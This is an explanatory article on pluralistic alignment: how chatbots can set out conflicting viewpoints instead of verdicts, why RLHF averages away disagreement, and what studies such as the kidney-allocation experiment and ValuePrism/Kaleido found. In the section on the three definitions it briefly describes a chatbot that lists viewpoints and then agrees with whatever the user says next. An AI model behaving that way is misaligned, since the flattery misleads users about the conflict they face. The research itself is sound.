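# How AI Systems Can Represent Conflicting Values in Their Answers

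## What it means for an answer to represent conflicting values

People often ask AI chatbots questions that facts can't settle because the relevant values conflict, such as whether to leave an ailing parent for a job abroad or whether gun laws should be stricter. A chatbot can reply with a verdict or give a plural answer, which is one response that sets out several incompatible viewpoints. A viewpoint is a position together with the values that support it. Research on plural answers is part of pluralistic alignment, the effort to build AI systems that serve people with differing values instead of one averaged set of preferences.

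Take a person with an offer of a three-year post abroad and a widowed mother who has Parkinson's disease and lives alone a few streets away. The person asks a chatbot whether to accept. A verdict might read:

> Take the job. Chances like this are rare, and your mother would want you to be happy. With a paid carer and regular video calls, you can support her from a distance.

A plural answer might read:

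> Thoughtful people answer this differently. Some would stay because your mother needs you now and they think a paid carer can't replace a child. Some would go because you have a life of your own to build, and they believe her illness doesn't change that. Others would look for a compromise, such as a one-year contract, and accept that it only partly meets each need. On any of these views, it matters how fast her illness is likely to progress, and her doctor can tell you more about that.

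The verdict depends on an unstated ranking of values that puts career first. This doesn't harm users who share that ranking, but someone who thinks a child's presence is what's at stake gets an answer that doesn't address their question.

The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre (1946) described a wartime version of the dilemma. A student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940 wanted to join the Free French Forces in England, but his mother lived only for him. Staying would certainly help her, while going might help a nation or might leave him in a Spanish camp or filling out forms at a desk. Sartre found that Christian charity and Kant's rule that one must treat people as ends could each support either choice. His advice was "You are free, therefore choose", which is neither a verdict nor a plural answer. He also held that no values exist before we choose, but one can accept the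 example without accepting that claim.

Sartre also argued that the student had half decided by choosing an adviser, since anyone who consults a priest of the Resistance knows roughly what the priest will recommend. Someone who asks a chatbot usually doesn't know what it will recommend, so an unstated ranking of values probably does more harm in a chatbot's answer than in the priest's.

### What value pluralism claims

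Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and cannot be ranked on a single scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) frames its dispute with monism as whether values such as happiness, liberty and friendship all reduce to one "supervalue". A utilitarian monist would judge the job offer by adding up its effects on the well-being of the user and the mother. The total may be hard to work out, but it would settle the question. A pluralist thinks that devotion to a parent and making one's own life are different goods, so more of one does not simply make up for less of the other.

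Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams developed an argument about regret that accounts for much of pluralism's appeal. A person can choose rightly and still reasonably regret the option they gave up. This regret makes sense if the rejected option was good in a different way, but it would be odd if that option only offered less of the same thing, such as ten pounds instead of twenty. The argument does not refute monism. A monist can accept that people do best to deliberate with many values in mind, and add that each value matters for what it contributes to a deeper one. This helps chatbot designers, because pluralists and monists can agree that the person with the job offer has several distinct considerations to weigh.

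People often confuse value pluralism with relativism, the view that truth about values depends on who holds them. Berlin (1998), in *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, denied being a relativist, arguing that favouring kindness over concentration camps is nothing like taking milk in one's coffee. He believed that human values are objective and limited in number ("let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26"), and that a person with enough imagination can see why someone else pursues a value they do not share. The same confusion persists in AI research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which classifies alignment papers by their theory of value, describes pluralism as recognising that values are "culturally relative".

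The difference between relativism and pluralism affects what goes into an answer. If relativism were true, no view about the mother's care would be wrong for the people who held it, and a chatbot would have no moral reason to leave any view out. A pluralist can say that abandoning her with nobody to help is wrong, and still hold that real values support both going and staying.

Value pluralism also differs from the observation that people disagree. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) borrows the "fact of reasonable pluralism" from the political philosopher John Rawls, which holds that even someone who had found the truth about morality would be unlikely to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason. People would therefore still disagree even if monism were proved. Values can also conflict where nobody disagrees. Sartre's student was torn even though nobody opposed him,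 and if every respondent to a poll felt the same pull both ways, they would all agree. So a plural answer can have two justifications, respect for people who would answer differently and accuracy about a question on which a single person may feel pulled both ways.

Uncertainty about facts is also different from a conflict of values. *The Fragmentation of Value* (Nagel, 1977) gives the case of a patient choosing between chemotherapy and surgery when no one knows which will work better. That choice is hard because information is missing. In the conflicts that concerned Nagel, a person may be fairly sure how each option will turn out and still be unable to combine the pros and cons into one judgment. Even judging that they balance would require comparable quantities. The job question involves both kinds of difficulty. The user can find out the likely course of the disease, the price of home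 care and whether the employer is willing to wait a year. Those facts might resolve the problem, or they might leave only the conflict of values.

### How training on preferences averages the conflict away

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these choices to give every response a single number, and further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual formula for the middle step, the Bradley–Terry model, is

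$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

where the left side is the probability that a rater prefers response $y$ to response $y'$, and $r$ is the score. Each response has one score for everybody. If raters differ, the formula puts the difference down to chance.

Suppose that "stay" beats "take the job" in 60 per cent of comparisons. The fitted scores then differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Two different groups of raters could produce that figure. In one, every rater would pick "stay" six times in ten. In the other, 60 raters out of 100 are certain that a child should stay and 40 are certain of the opposite. The reward model learns only from the average across raters, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls the pooled win probability, and that average is 0.6 for both groups. In this sense RLHF treats disagreement as noise,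 or, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) puts it, takes conflicting preferences for noisy observations of a common truth. More pairwise choices would not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the different types of rater, and that telling them apart requires rankings of at least three responses.

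Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the single score, which hides disagreement, ranks responses by Borda count if there are unlimited comparisons and the reward model is flexible enough to fit them. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose the job question has a third response: "This is a very personal decision, so weigh the pros and cons and talk to your family." Of 100 raters, 40 put "go" first, this bland response second and "stay" last. Another 40 have the reverse order. The remaining 20 like the bland response best and split evenly over the other two. The bland response wins even though only a fifth of the raters put it first, because it beats each rival by 60 to 40 and so averages 0.6, while "go" and "stay" average 0.45 each.

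Later training can magnify a small lead. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, each response's final probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours higher-scoring responses. The bland response leads by 0.41 points. If all three responses start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 5, the chatbot will give the bland one about 79 per cent of the time. The bland response offends nobody because it contains no viewpoint, so it is not a plural answer.

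A minority with a lot at stake can lose out in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, but the students who need the grant may never hear of it.

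Some disagreement among raters is noise, though. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' choices range from stable preferences to answers with no preference behind them, and that the field has no tools yet for telling where a given choice falls. The mathematics also allows a plural answer to win if raters like it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) allow for this in *Position*, a roadmap for pluralistic alignment, but they point to evidence that people favour assertive answers. They also used questions from international opinion surveys to compare models before and after alignment training. For the larger of the two LLaMA2 models they tested, the distance between its spread of answers and that of US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53, on a measure where 0 means identical. Almost every other comparison went the same way. Those models are now generations old,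 but the averaging argument predicts a change in this direction.

A single score is a poor record of even one person's values, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that people sometimes have "preferential gaps", where they neither prefer one option nor rate the two equally. Their example, which is close to the job question, is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedoms. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues more generally that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. This limits what a score can express, but not what a chatbot can write, because a reward model can give a high score to a paragraph that describes two options without ranking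 them.

### Three definitions of a pluralistic model

Sorensen and colleagues start by separating correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree. The set of all reasonable answers to a question $x$ is the Overton window, a phrase the authors borrow from political science, where it means the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. In symbols,

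$$W(x) = \{\, y \in \mathcal{Y} : (x, y) \in \mathcal{R} \,\}$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ contains all possible answers and $\mathcal{R}$ contains the pairs of question and answer that count as reasonable.

Overton pluralism is the aim that a single response contain every viewpoint in $W(x)$. For the job question, $W(x)$ includes going, staying and the various compromises. The plural answer quoted earlier attempts this but arguably falls short, because it leaves out the view that the mother's own wishes should matter most.

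Steerable pluralism is the goal of having a model answer faithfully from whatever value or perspective someone tells it to adopt. If the user adds that duty to one's parents comes first in their family, a steerable model reasons from that duty and may well reach a verdict. Its answer must follow from the duty as people who live by it understand it, so an answer based on a caricature of a traditional family would fail, even if it differed from what the model would otherwise have said.

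Distributional pluralism is the aim that a model give each answer as often as a given population does. Suppose that, on the job question, 50 per cent of a country's adults say "stay", 30 per cent say "go" and 20 per cent favour a compromise. A model that matched this population would say "stay" in about 500 of 1,000 replies. That is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but the person with the sick mother, asking once, would get only one of the three answers, chosen by chance.

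A model can meet one of these aims and fail another. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows this with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model might list every defensible position but misjudge how many residents hold each one, or match the residents' overall split but reason badly when told to put people with limited mobility first. Overton pluralism matters most to a person seeking advice, because it is the only aim that requires the conflict to appear in the single response they read. It is also the least studied. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by aim and by whose views served as the standard. Of the resulting 38 entries, 4 concerned Overton pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and 18 distributional pluralism.

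The better-studied aims still help a model give a plural answer. A model that can argue faithfully from filial duty, and then from the importance of living one's own life, can supply the parts of such an answer. It can also continue from whichever value the user then says matters most. Data on how many people hold each view can help reveal a missing viewpoint. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that reporting the support for each view may also guard against false balance, which means presenting a poorly supported position as equal to a well-supported one.

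Even if an answer covers every viewpoint, the conflict between them may not stay visible. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that the whole interaction must be pluralistic, so a chatbot that lists three viewpoints and then agrees with whatever the user says next would fall short.

To represent conflicting values well in an answer, a model first has to recognise that the question depends on them, then choose which viewpoints to include and bring them together in one response. Its developers have to test whether people find their own view in the answer, and keep it from becoming impersonal. They also have to determine how much of the decision to leave to the user, and check how the answer affects the user's own judgment.

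## Telling a value conflict from a question with one right answer

A chatbot that gave a plural answer to every question would often mislead people. Someone who asks whether Parkinson's disease gets worse over time needs to hear that it does, and a range of viewpoints would only confuse them. So the model first has to work out what kind of question it has received. It can do this by asking four things in order:

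1. Does the question have a correct answer? If it does, the model should give that answer.
2. Are the relevant facts missing or in dispute? If so, the model should describe the evidence, or tell the user what they could find out.
3. Would people who agreed on the facts still answer differently because their values differ? If so, the question calls for a plural answer.
4. Do the values conflict for the person who is asking? If so, the plural answer should be about that person's own options and what each would cost them, and not only about what other people think.

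A question can involve both disputed facts and a conflict of values, so a model that finds one should still check for the other.

The first check relies on the distinction that Sorensen and colleagues draw between correct and reasonable answers. They count an answer as correct if nearly everyone agrees with it, so moral questions can have correct answers too. If the user asked whether to empty their mother's bank account to pay for the move, no experiment could verify that the answer is no, but almost everybody would say so, and the chatbot should too. A moral topic is therefore a poor sign of a value conflict. One weakness of this definition is that an overwhelming majority can be wrong about a fact. When good evidence contradicts popular opinion, the model should follow the evidence.

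"Does Parkinson's disease get worse over time?" has a correct answer. "Would stricter gun laws reduce the number of murders?" is also a factual question, but its answer depends on the law and on how one interprets some contested studies. The user's values have no bearing on it, so the chatbot should explain the evidence and its limits rather than give liberals one answer and conservatives another. "Should gun laws be stricter?" would divide even people who had drawn the same conclusions from the same studies, because some care more about the freedom to own a gun and others care more about preventing deaths. Many of these people don't feel torn themselves. "Should I take the job abroad?" would also divide people, but the person asking may be torn as well.

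The wording of a question often doesn't show whether the user is torn. Someone who asks about the job offer may have grown up believing that duty to a parent comes first, and only want help turning it down. Asking the user a short question would usually clear this up.

A model gives false balance when it treats a settled question as open. If it treats an open question as settled, its verdict depends on a ranking of values that the user can't see.

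### What makes a choice hard

A person can feel torn even when their values don't conflict, because the two options might be equally good or the person might not know enough about them. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) describes a hard choice as one where each option is better in some relevant respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. The job offer fits this, since going is better for the user's career and staying is better for the mother.

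Philosophers use the small improvement test to check whether two options are equal. Suppose the user has thought about the job for weeks and finds neither going nor staying better. The employer then adds £1,000 a year to the salary, and the user agrees that this makes the job better than it was. If going and staying had been exactly equal, the raise would settle the matter, in the same way that a ten-pound note and a penny are worth more than a ten-pound note. But the user may well be as torn as before. In that case the two options weren't equal to begin with. The argument runs as follows:

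1. Going is neither better nor worse than staying.
2. Going with the raise is better than going without it.
3. Going with the raise is still not better than staying.
4. If going and staying were equal, going with the raise would have to be better than staying, which contradicts the third line.
5. So going is not better than staying, not worse, and not equally good.

The test works only if the improvement concerns something that matters to the choice. An extra £1,000 is no test for a person who doesn't care about money. The improvement also has to be big enough for the person to notice, but a very large one might settle even a hard choice, for example if the employer let the user work from home every other month.

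*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal, as many decision theorists do. Chang uses the word more narrowly, for things that have no common unit of measurement, and argues that lacking a common unit isn't what makes choices hard. No unit measures how much an apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each contribute to a person's well-being, yet the achievement plainly contributes more.

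On Chang's account, going and staying are on a par, which means that they can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equal. It therefore makes sense for a chatbot to talk through the advantages of each. If the options could not be compared, it would be hard to see how anyone could choose between them for a reason, and a chatbot would have little to offer.

The main rival view is that hard choices are hard only because people don't know enough. Chang calls ignorance perhaps the most widely accepted explanation, although Wang describes the view as a minority position among philosophers and decision theorists. Someone who holds it can explain the result of the small improvement test. Suppose that staying is worth 100 points to the user and going is worth 97, but the user can judge the value of each option only to within 10 points. A raise worth one point increases the value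 of going to 98. The user still can't tell which option is better, even though staying was better all along. On this view, the first line of the argument is false, but the user can't know that.

Chang replies by looking for hard choices where nothing is left to find out. If you taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie to decide which tastes better to you right now, you are the authority on that question, and you might judge that neither does. If you then add whipped cream to the pie, so that it definitely tastes better than before, you might still judge that neither tastes better than the other. If someone objects that the cream made too little difference to notice, you can add more. Chang makes the same argument about a more serious choice, between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache. Where people lack this authority, she argues that they can be justified in their judgment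 without knowledge, as long as they are confident enough given what is at stake, like a commuter who is fairly sure the kitchen light is off and doesn't go back to check.

The dessert example is good evidence that ignorance isn't the only source of hard choices. It is weaker evidence about the job offer, because the user is not an authority on how the mother's illness will develop or how lonely she would be, so ignorance probably explains part of the difficulty. John Broome and others defend another view, that it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang objects that it would then always be reasonable to pick either one arbitrarily, and that this leaves out what makes a hard choice hard.

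A chatbot can answer well without taking sides in this dispute. On any of these views, it should tell the user which facts would help, and it shouldn't call one option better unless its reasons support that. If hard choices are hard only because people don't know enough, enough research would in principle reveal the better option. But if Chang is right, there may be no better option to find, so a chatbot shouldn't promise that a longer list of pros and cons will reveal one.

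### Why weighted sums and Pareto frontiers miss hard choices

Wang argues that AI agents that optimise cannot identify hard choices, and calls this the identification problem. Such agents usually handle several objectives in one of two ways.

One way is to add the objectives up. The planning software in a self-driving car typically gives weights to safety, comfort, progress and so on, and picks the path with the best total. Suppose a program did the same with the job offer, scoring each option out of 10. Going gets 9 for career and 3 for care of the mother, while staying gets 4 for career and 8 for care. If $w$ is the weight on career, the total is

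$$\text{score} = w \times \text{career} + (1 - w) \times \text{care}$$

With $w = 0.5$, both options score 6. Any other value of $w$ gives one option a higher total from the start. The program can only treat the equal scores as a tie, though this looks like a hard choice. If the raise increases the career score of the option to go from 9 to 9.1, that option's total becomes 6.05 and it wins. Any improvement breaks a tie in a weighted sum, so the program can never stay undecided the way the user does. Weighted sums rely on the assumption that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Decision theorists call this assumption completeness, and incommensurable options violate it.

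The other way is to find the Pareto frontier, which is the set of options that cannot be improved on one measure without a loss on another. Going and staying are both on it. A worse job in the same foreign city, with 7 for career and 3 for care, is not, because going does better on career and no worse on care. But two options can both be on the frontier even when the choice between them is easy. A third job, at a remote station with no telephone, might score 9.1 for career and 0 for care. It would be on the frontier because nothing beats it on career, yet hardly anyone who loved their mother would hesitate to turn it down in favour of the original job. In Wang's more drastic example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both Pareto optimal, because each is better than the other on at least one measure.

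A frontier also can't distinguish a hard choice from indifference. Wang compares a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges with a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges. Suppose a shopper values two apples as much as three oranges. If each apple counts as 3 points and each orange as 2, both bundles are worth 17 points ($9 + 8$ and $3 + 14$), so this shopper is indifferent. Another shopper might be unable to rank the bundles, and might still be unable to if a grape were added to one. Both bundles are on the frontier for both shoppers, because the frontier depends on how much fruit is in each bundle, not on how the shopper compares them.

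Frontiers are still useful for ruling out bad options. Wang describes researchers simulating hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States, ruling out any that another rule beat on every count, and leaving the choice among the rest to policymakers. *The Specification Trap* objects that a system that has to act must still pick one option from the frontier, and can do so only by applying hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person. This is less of a problem for a chatbot giving advice, because it can describe several options without picking one, but it still has to identify which of them present the user with a real conflict.

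Wang argues that developers can't detect hard choices by checking how evenly a model divides its probability between two answers. A 50/50 split could reflect a hard choice, but it could equally reflect a tie or a lack of information.

Data on people's choices have the same gap. If a traveller picks Lisbon over Barcelona, they may have preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or deliberated until they came to prefer it, and the record looks the same each time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models what happens when researchers force people to choose between options they can't rank. It assumes that people choose by weighting each value, and that the weights vary slightly between occasions. In the job example, a person chooses to go whenever $w$ is above 0.5, so someone whose $w$ drifts between 0.48 and 0.52 would go on some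 days and stay on others. They would look irrational to anyone who assumed they had a complete ranking, and a reward model would treat the variation as random.

Wang's proposed remedy is to use several sets of weights at once. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who suggest that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a torn person to a jury whose members each have a different ranking. In an AI system, each juror would be a reward model with its own weights, and the system would count a choice as settled only if all of them agreed. Here are the scores from two such jurors for the job offer:

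| Option | Weight on career 0.4 | Weight on career 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Going | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Going, with the raise | 5.44 | 6.66 |
| Going, with every other month at home | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Remote station | 3.64 | 5.46 |

The jurors disagree about whether to go or stay, so the system would flag the choice as hard. They still disagree after the raise, which is the pattern the small improvement test detects. If the employer lets the user spend every other month at home, the care score for going rises from 3 to 5, and both jurors favour going. Both also rank the original job above the remote station, so the system would correctly treat that choice as easy.

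The difficulty is choosing the jurors. With weights of 0.55 and 0.65, both would rank "go" first, so the ensemble would not flag a hard choice. With weights of 0.01 and 0.99, even the remote station would look like a serious option. Someone has to decide which weights are reasonable, which is a value judgment the method can't supply. Wang presents the ensemble as an untested conceptual sketch and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model.

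Language models may already contain something like a jury. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, studied seven models on four tasks and found that their choices were sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A mixture of several rankings often explained these inconsistencies better than a single ranking with random errors. Developers might therefore be able to extract a jury from one model instead of building one. But a user who gets one verdict would see the result of only one ranking and wouldn't know that the others existed.

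### Whether language models recognise hard choices

Wang accepts that the argument about optimisers may not apply directly to language models. A chatbot can discuss several objectives and say that a choice is hard, but Wang thinks it isn't making the choice, because it has no stake in the seafood or the weather in Lisbon and produces its advice by predicting text. Wang also argues that no study has shown that language models can identify incommensurable options. Studies of their economic choices assume that every pair of options can be ranked. Studies of dilemmas tend to count any clash between principles as a dilemma, which is the same mistake as relying on the Pareto frontier.

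A model could in theory learn to predict which choices people find incommensurable. Wang doubts that this is feasible, because existing data rarely distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty, and most people don't know the concept. That seems too pessimistic for a chatbot, which can talk to the person making the choice. It could ask, "If one option came with an extra £1,000 a year, would that settle it?" The user doesn't need to know any philosophy to answer. If they say no, the options probably weren't equal, though the user may still lack information.

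The best-known evidence on how often models hesitate comes from *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, 14 scenarios in which two patients need the same kidney. The patients could differ in age, how much they drank and how many dependents they had. Nine scenarios varied only one of these, and five involved a trade-off. Each model answered the full set 60 times.

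When the models had to choose a patient, each model nearly always gave the same answer on every run. Only 0.24 to 6.31 per cent of a model's answers went against its own usual choice, while 17.31 per cent of people's answers went against the majority. Different models could still disagree. One scenario offered a choice between a 32-year-old with two dependents and an 18-year-old with none, neither of whom drank. DeepSeek-V3 chose the 18-year-old every time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old 97 per cent of the time. A user who consulted only one of these models would have received a confident answer with no sign that the other disagreed.

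The researchers then added a third option, "Flip a coin". The scenarios came from a survey in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), which had offered the same option to 62 people. They chose it in 275 of their 930 answers, or about 30 per cent. The models seldom chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still much less than people. Dickerson and colleagues also tried replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash somewhat, but the models rarely expressed indecision with any of these options.

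A coin flip doesn't always indicate a hard choice. McElfresh and colleagues list several reasons why people are indecisive: the options may be too similar, both may be unappealing or both attractive, or each may be better in a different way. Only the last resembles a conflict of values. Their survey does show that people weren't simply treating the patients as equal. Another group of 60 people answered the same questions without the coin, and gave 83 per cent of their votes to the more popular patient in each pair. If people had flipped the coin because they saw the patients as equal, splitting each flip evenly between the two patients should have produced about the same figure in the group that had the coin. It produced 77 per cent, a statistically significant difference.

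Training can make models decline to choose more often, but it is harder to make them do so in the cases where people would. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people who could flip a coin instead of choosing. None of the models chose the coin flip before training, and they often did afterwards. The most accurate model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 66 per cent of people's decisions after training, up from 45 per cent. Yet more than 60 per cent of the models' coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped the coin.

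The kidney study used models from 2024 and early 2025, but later work has found a similar tendency in newer ones. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested ranked nearly every pair of options. When two options were almost identical, the models' choices depended partly on the order of the options, so at least some of these rankings didn't reflect a stable preference.

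*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026), a follow-up involving two members of the kidney team, tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model OSS-120B. The models were given a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. If someone ranks four items in the order A, B, C, D, for example, the ranking doesn't show whether they would rather have A and D together or B and C together. All four models nearly always chose the bundle with the top-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. These questions lacked information and didn't involve a conflict of values, so the result is only indirect evidence about hard choices. But a chatbot with the same habit could conclude that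 a user who says their career matters most should take the job, however much they would lose by going.

Other evidence suggests that models will decline to decide if they have a suitable way to do so. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gave six models ethical dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a project about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and let them hand the decision to someone else. They did so in between 68 and 100 per cent of the dilemmas. Llama 3.3 70B handed over at least 97 per cent. In the kidney study, the same model never chose the coin when Dickerson and colleagues ran it at their lowest and highest settings for randomness. The two studies used different dilemmas, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, leaving a life to chance is very different from leaving the decision to someone else, and a model's refusal to flip a coin may reveal little about whether it can recognise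 a conflict.

A model that declined every question would score 100 per cent on a test made up only of dilemmas, so a high score doesn't show that a model can tell hard choices from easy ones. Hosseini and colleagues found signs of this problem when they asked models whether a person preferred one item to another and added the option "there is not enough information to decide". Gemini 2.5 Pro became better at spotting questions that had no answer, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet also began to choose the option when it had enough information to work out the answer. A fair test of whether a chatbot recognises value conflicts therefore needs plenty of questions with a right answer.

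## Choosing which viewpoints to include

After a model recognises that a question involves a conflict of values, it still needs a list of viewpoints to present. Researchers have drawn such lists from opinion polls, free-text answers, model output checked by people, and written moral or religious traditions, but none of these sources covers every view worth including.

### Polls, crowds and traditions

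Polls are the best source for how many people hold each view. The GlobalOpinionQA collection records how people in different countries answered the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. The version used in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has 2,088 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as religion, government and social norms. But as Wu and Bodhwani point out, respondents can't select a view that the form doesn't offer. If a poll about the job offer listed only "stay" and "go", the one-year contract would never come up. Multiple-choice answers also don't include reasons, so a poll usually records people's positions but not the values behind them.

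People who answer in their own words can give their reasons and suggest options the researchers hadn't thought of. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu et al., 2025) grouped a representative sample of 1,208 Americans by viewpoint. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana et al., 2026) used online discussions instead. Such discussions are plentiful, but the people in them chose to take part, so counting comments doesn't show how common a view is. Someone also has to decide when two comments express the same view and which views are worth keeping. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) lists deciding which views to keep among the field's open problems.

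Written traditions contain arguments that few people would think of while answering a survey. Confucian writers, for instance, have debated for centuries what a child owes a parent. But traditions contain disagreements, and their members don't always follow the texts. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) describes hyder.ai, a chatbot built around Shia Islamic sources that aims to tell users where scholars differ. Its makers still have to decide which sources and authorities define the tradition.

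### ValuePrism and Kaleido

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, had a model write the list and asked people to check it. They built their dataset, ValuePrism, in four steps:

1. They collected 1.3 million situations that people had typed into Delphi, an online demo that gave moral judgments, and filtered them down to 31,000. One example is telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings.
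2. For each situation, GPT-4 listed the relevant values, rights and duties, about seven in all. Here a value is a good or ideal that people pursue, a right is a claim that someone has against others, and a duty is an obligation that someone owes.
3. GPT-4 explained each entry and marked whether it supported the action, opposed it or could do either. Honesty opposes the lie, for example, and the friend's well-being supports it.
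4. Crowdworkers checked a tenth of the 218,000 entries. All three checkers approved the entry in 91 per cent of cases, and the support label in 87 per cent.

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on this dataset. Given a new situation, the system generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties, discards those that score low on relevance, removes near-duplicates and scores what remains. The relevance score is Kaleido's probability for "relevant" rather than "irrelevant". The support score consists of three probabilities, for "supports", "opposes" and "either". In an example published with their code, the value "Health" has a relevance score of 0.9975 for the action "Do a pushup" and a 0.9996 probability of supporting it.

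Kaleido's relevance score is an imperfect measure of what people find relevant, because the model learned to predict what GPT-4 would list. Its training data treated the entries GPT-4 had listed for a situation as relevant and entries from other situations as irrelevant. The researchers collected 18 human judgments on each of 700 entries, and Kaleido's scores correlated only weakly with the share of people who called an entry relevant (0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size).

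Kaleido can also combine its scores into an overall judgment of an action $a$:

$$V(a) = \sum_{v} R(v \mid a) \times V(v \mid a)$$

where $R$ is the relevance of each value, right or duty $v$, and $V(v \mid a)$ is its support for the action. Suppose that for taking the job abroad, the duty to care for a parent has a relevance of 0.9 and opposes going, while personal growth has a relevance of 0.8 and supports it. The weights then divide about 53 to 47 against going. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues found that an even spread like this was a sign that a scenario was ambiguous or controversial, so Kaleido could help a chatbot notice contested questions. As with any even split, though, it doesn't show why the question is contested.

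Repeating a concern changes the sum. If the list also contained "family loyalty", which expresses nearly the same concern as the duty to care, with a relevance of 0.7 and opposed to going, the split would become 67 to 33. Kaleido's filter for near-duplicates is meant to prevent this, but ValuePrism itself contains many. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used the dataset to train models to write answers that present several perspectives. They found that only 48.0 per cent of samples were free of redundant perspectives, and their cleaning raised the figure to 90.8 per cent.

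Omissions from the list are harder to detect. When Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to add anything missing, the workers made suggestions only 0.35 per cent of the time. A separate group of 613 people from varied backgrounds judged 683 entries, and the researchers found no significant differences between demographic groups. But all 613 lived in the United States, and approving a plausible list is easier than thinking of what it lacks. Wu and Bodhwani argue that even a diverse panel of raters can't reveal omissions unless researchers look for views that models don't usually produce. One way to do this is to compare the list with a written source. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues checked ValuePrism against the 41 rights they found in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and it contained all but one.

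A viewpoint also includes more than a value marked "supports" or "opposes". Kaleido can mark personal growth as a reason to go and duty to a parent as a reason not to, but it scores one proposed action at a time, so it wouldn't generate the one-year contract as an option.

ValuePrism and Kaleido are best treated as a starting point. GPT-4 is several generations old, and later researchers have mostly used ValuePrism and Kaleido as raw material, as Fu and colleagues did, or as measuring tools.

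### Values that people mention and models neglect

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used Kaleido to compare the values of models with those of a crowd. They took dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, such as refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, and ask whether they were in the wrong. Because models may have seen these posts in training, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword them and kept only the 7.2 per cent that it never identified as resembling the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, each with a written reason.

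The researchers asked ten models about each dilemma as many times as people had answered it, and compared the shares of human and model answers that called the behaviour acceptable. The best single models differed from people by an average of 25 percentage points, the gap there would be if 60 per cent of people and 85 per cent of a model's answers called a behaviour acceptable. A panel of several models did slightly better, at 22 points. Models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. When people divided about evenly, the panel's gap grew to around 30 points, and even the best models often repeated one verdict.

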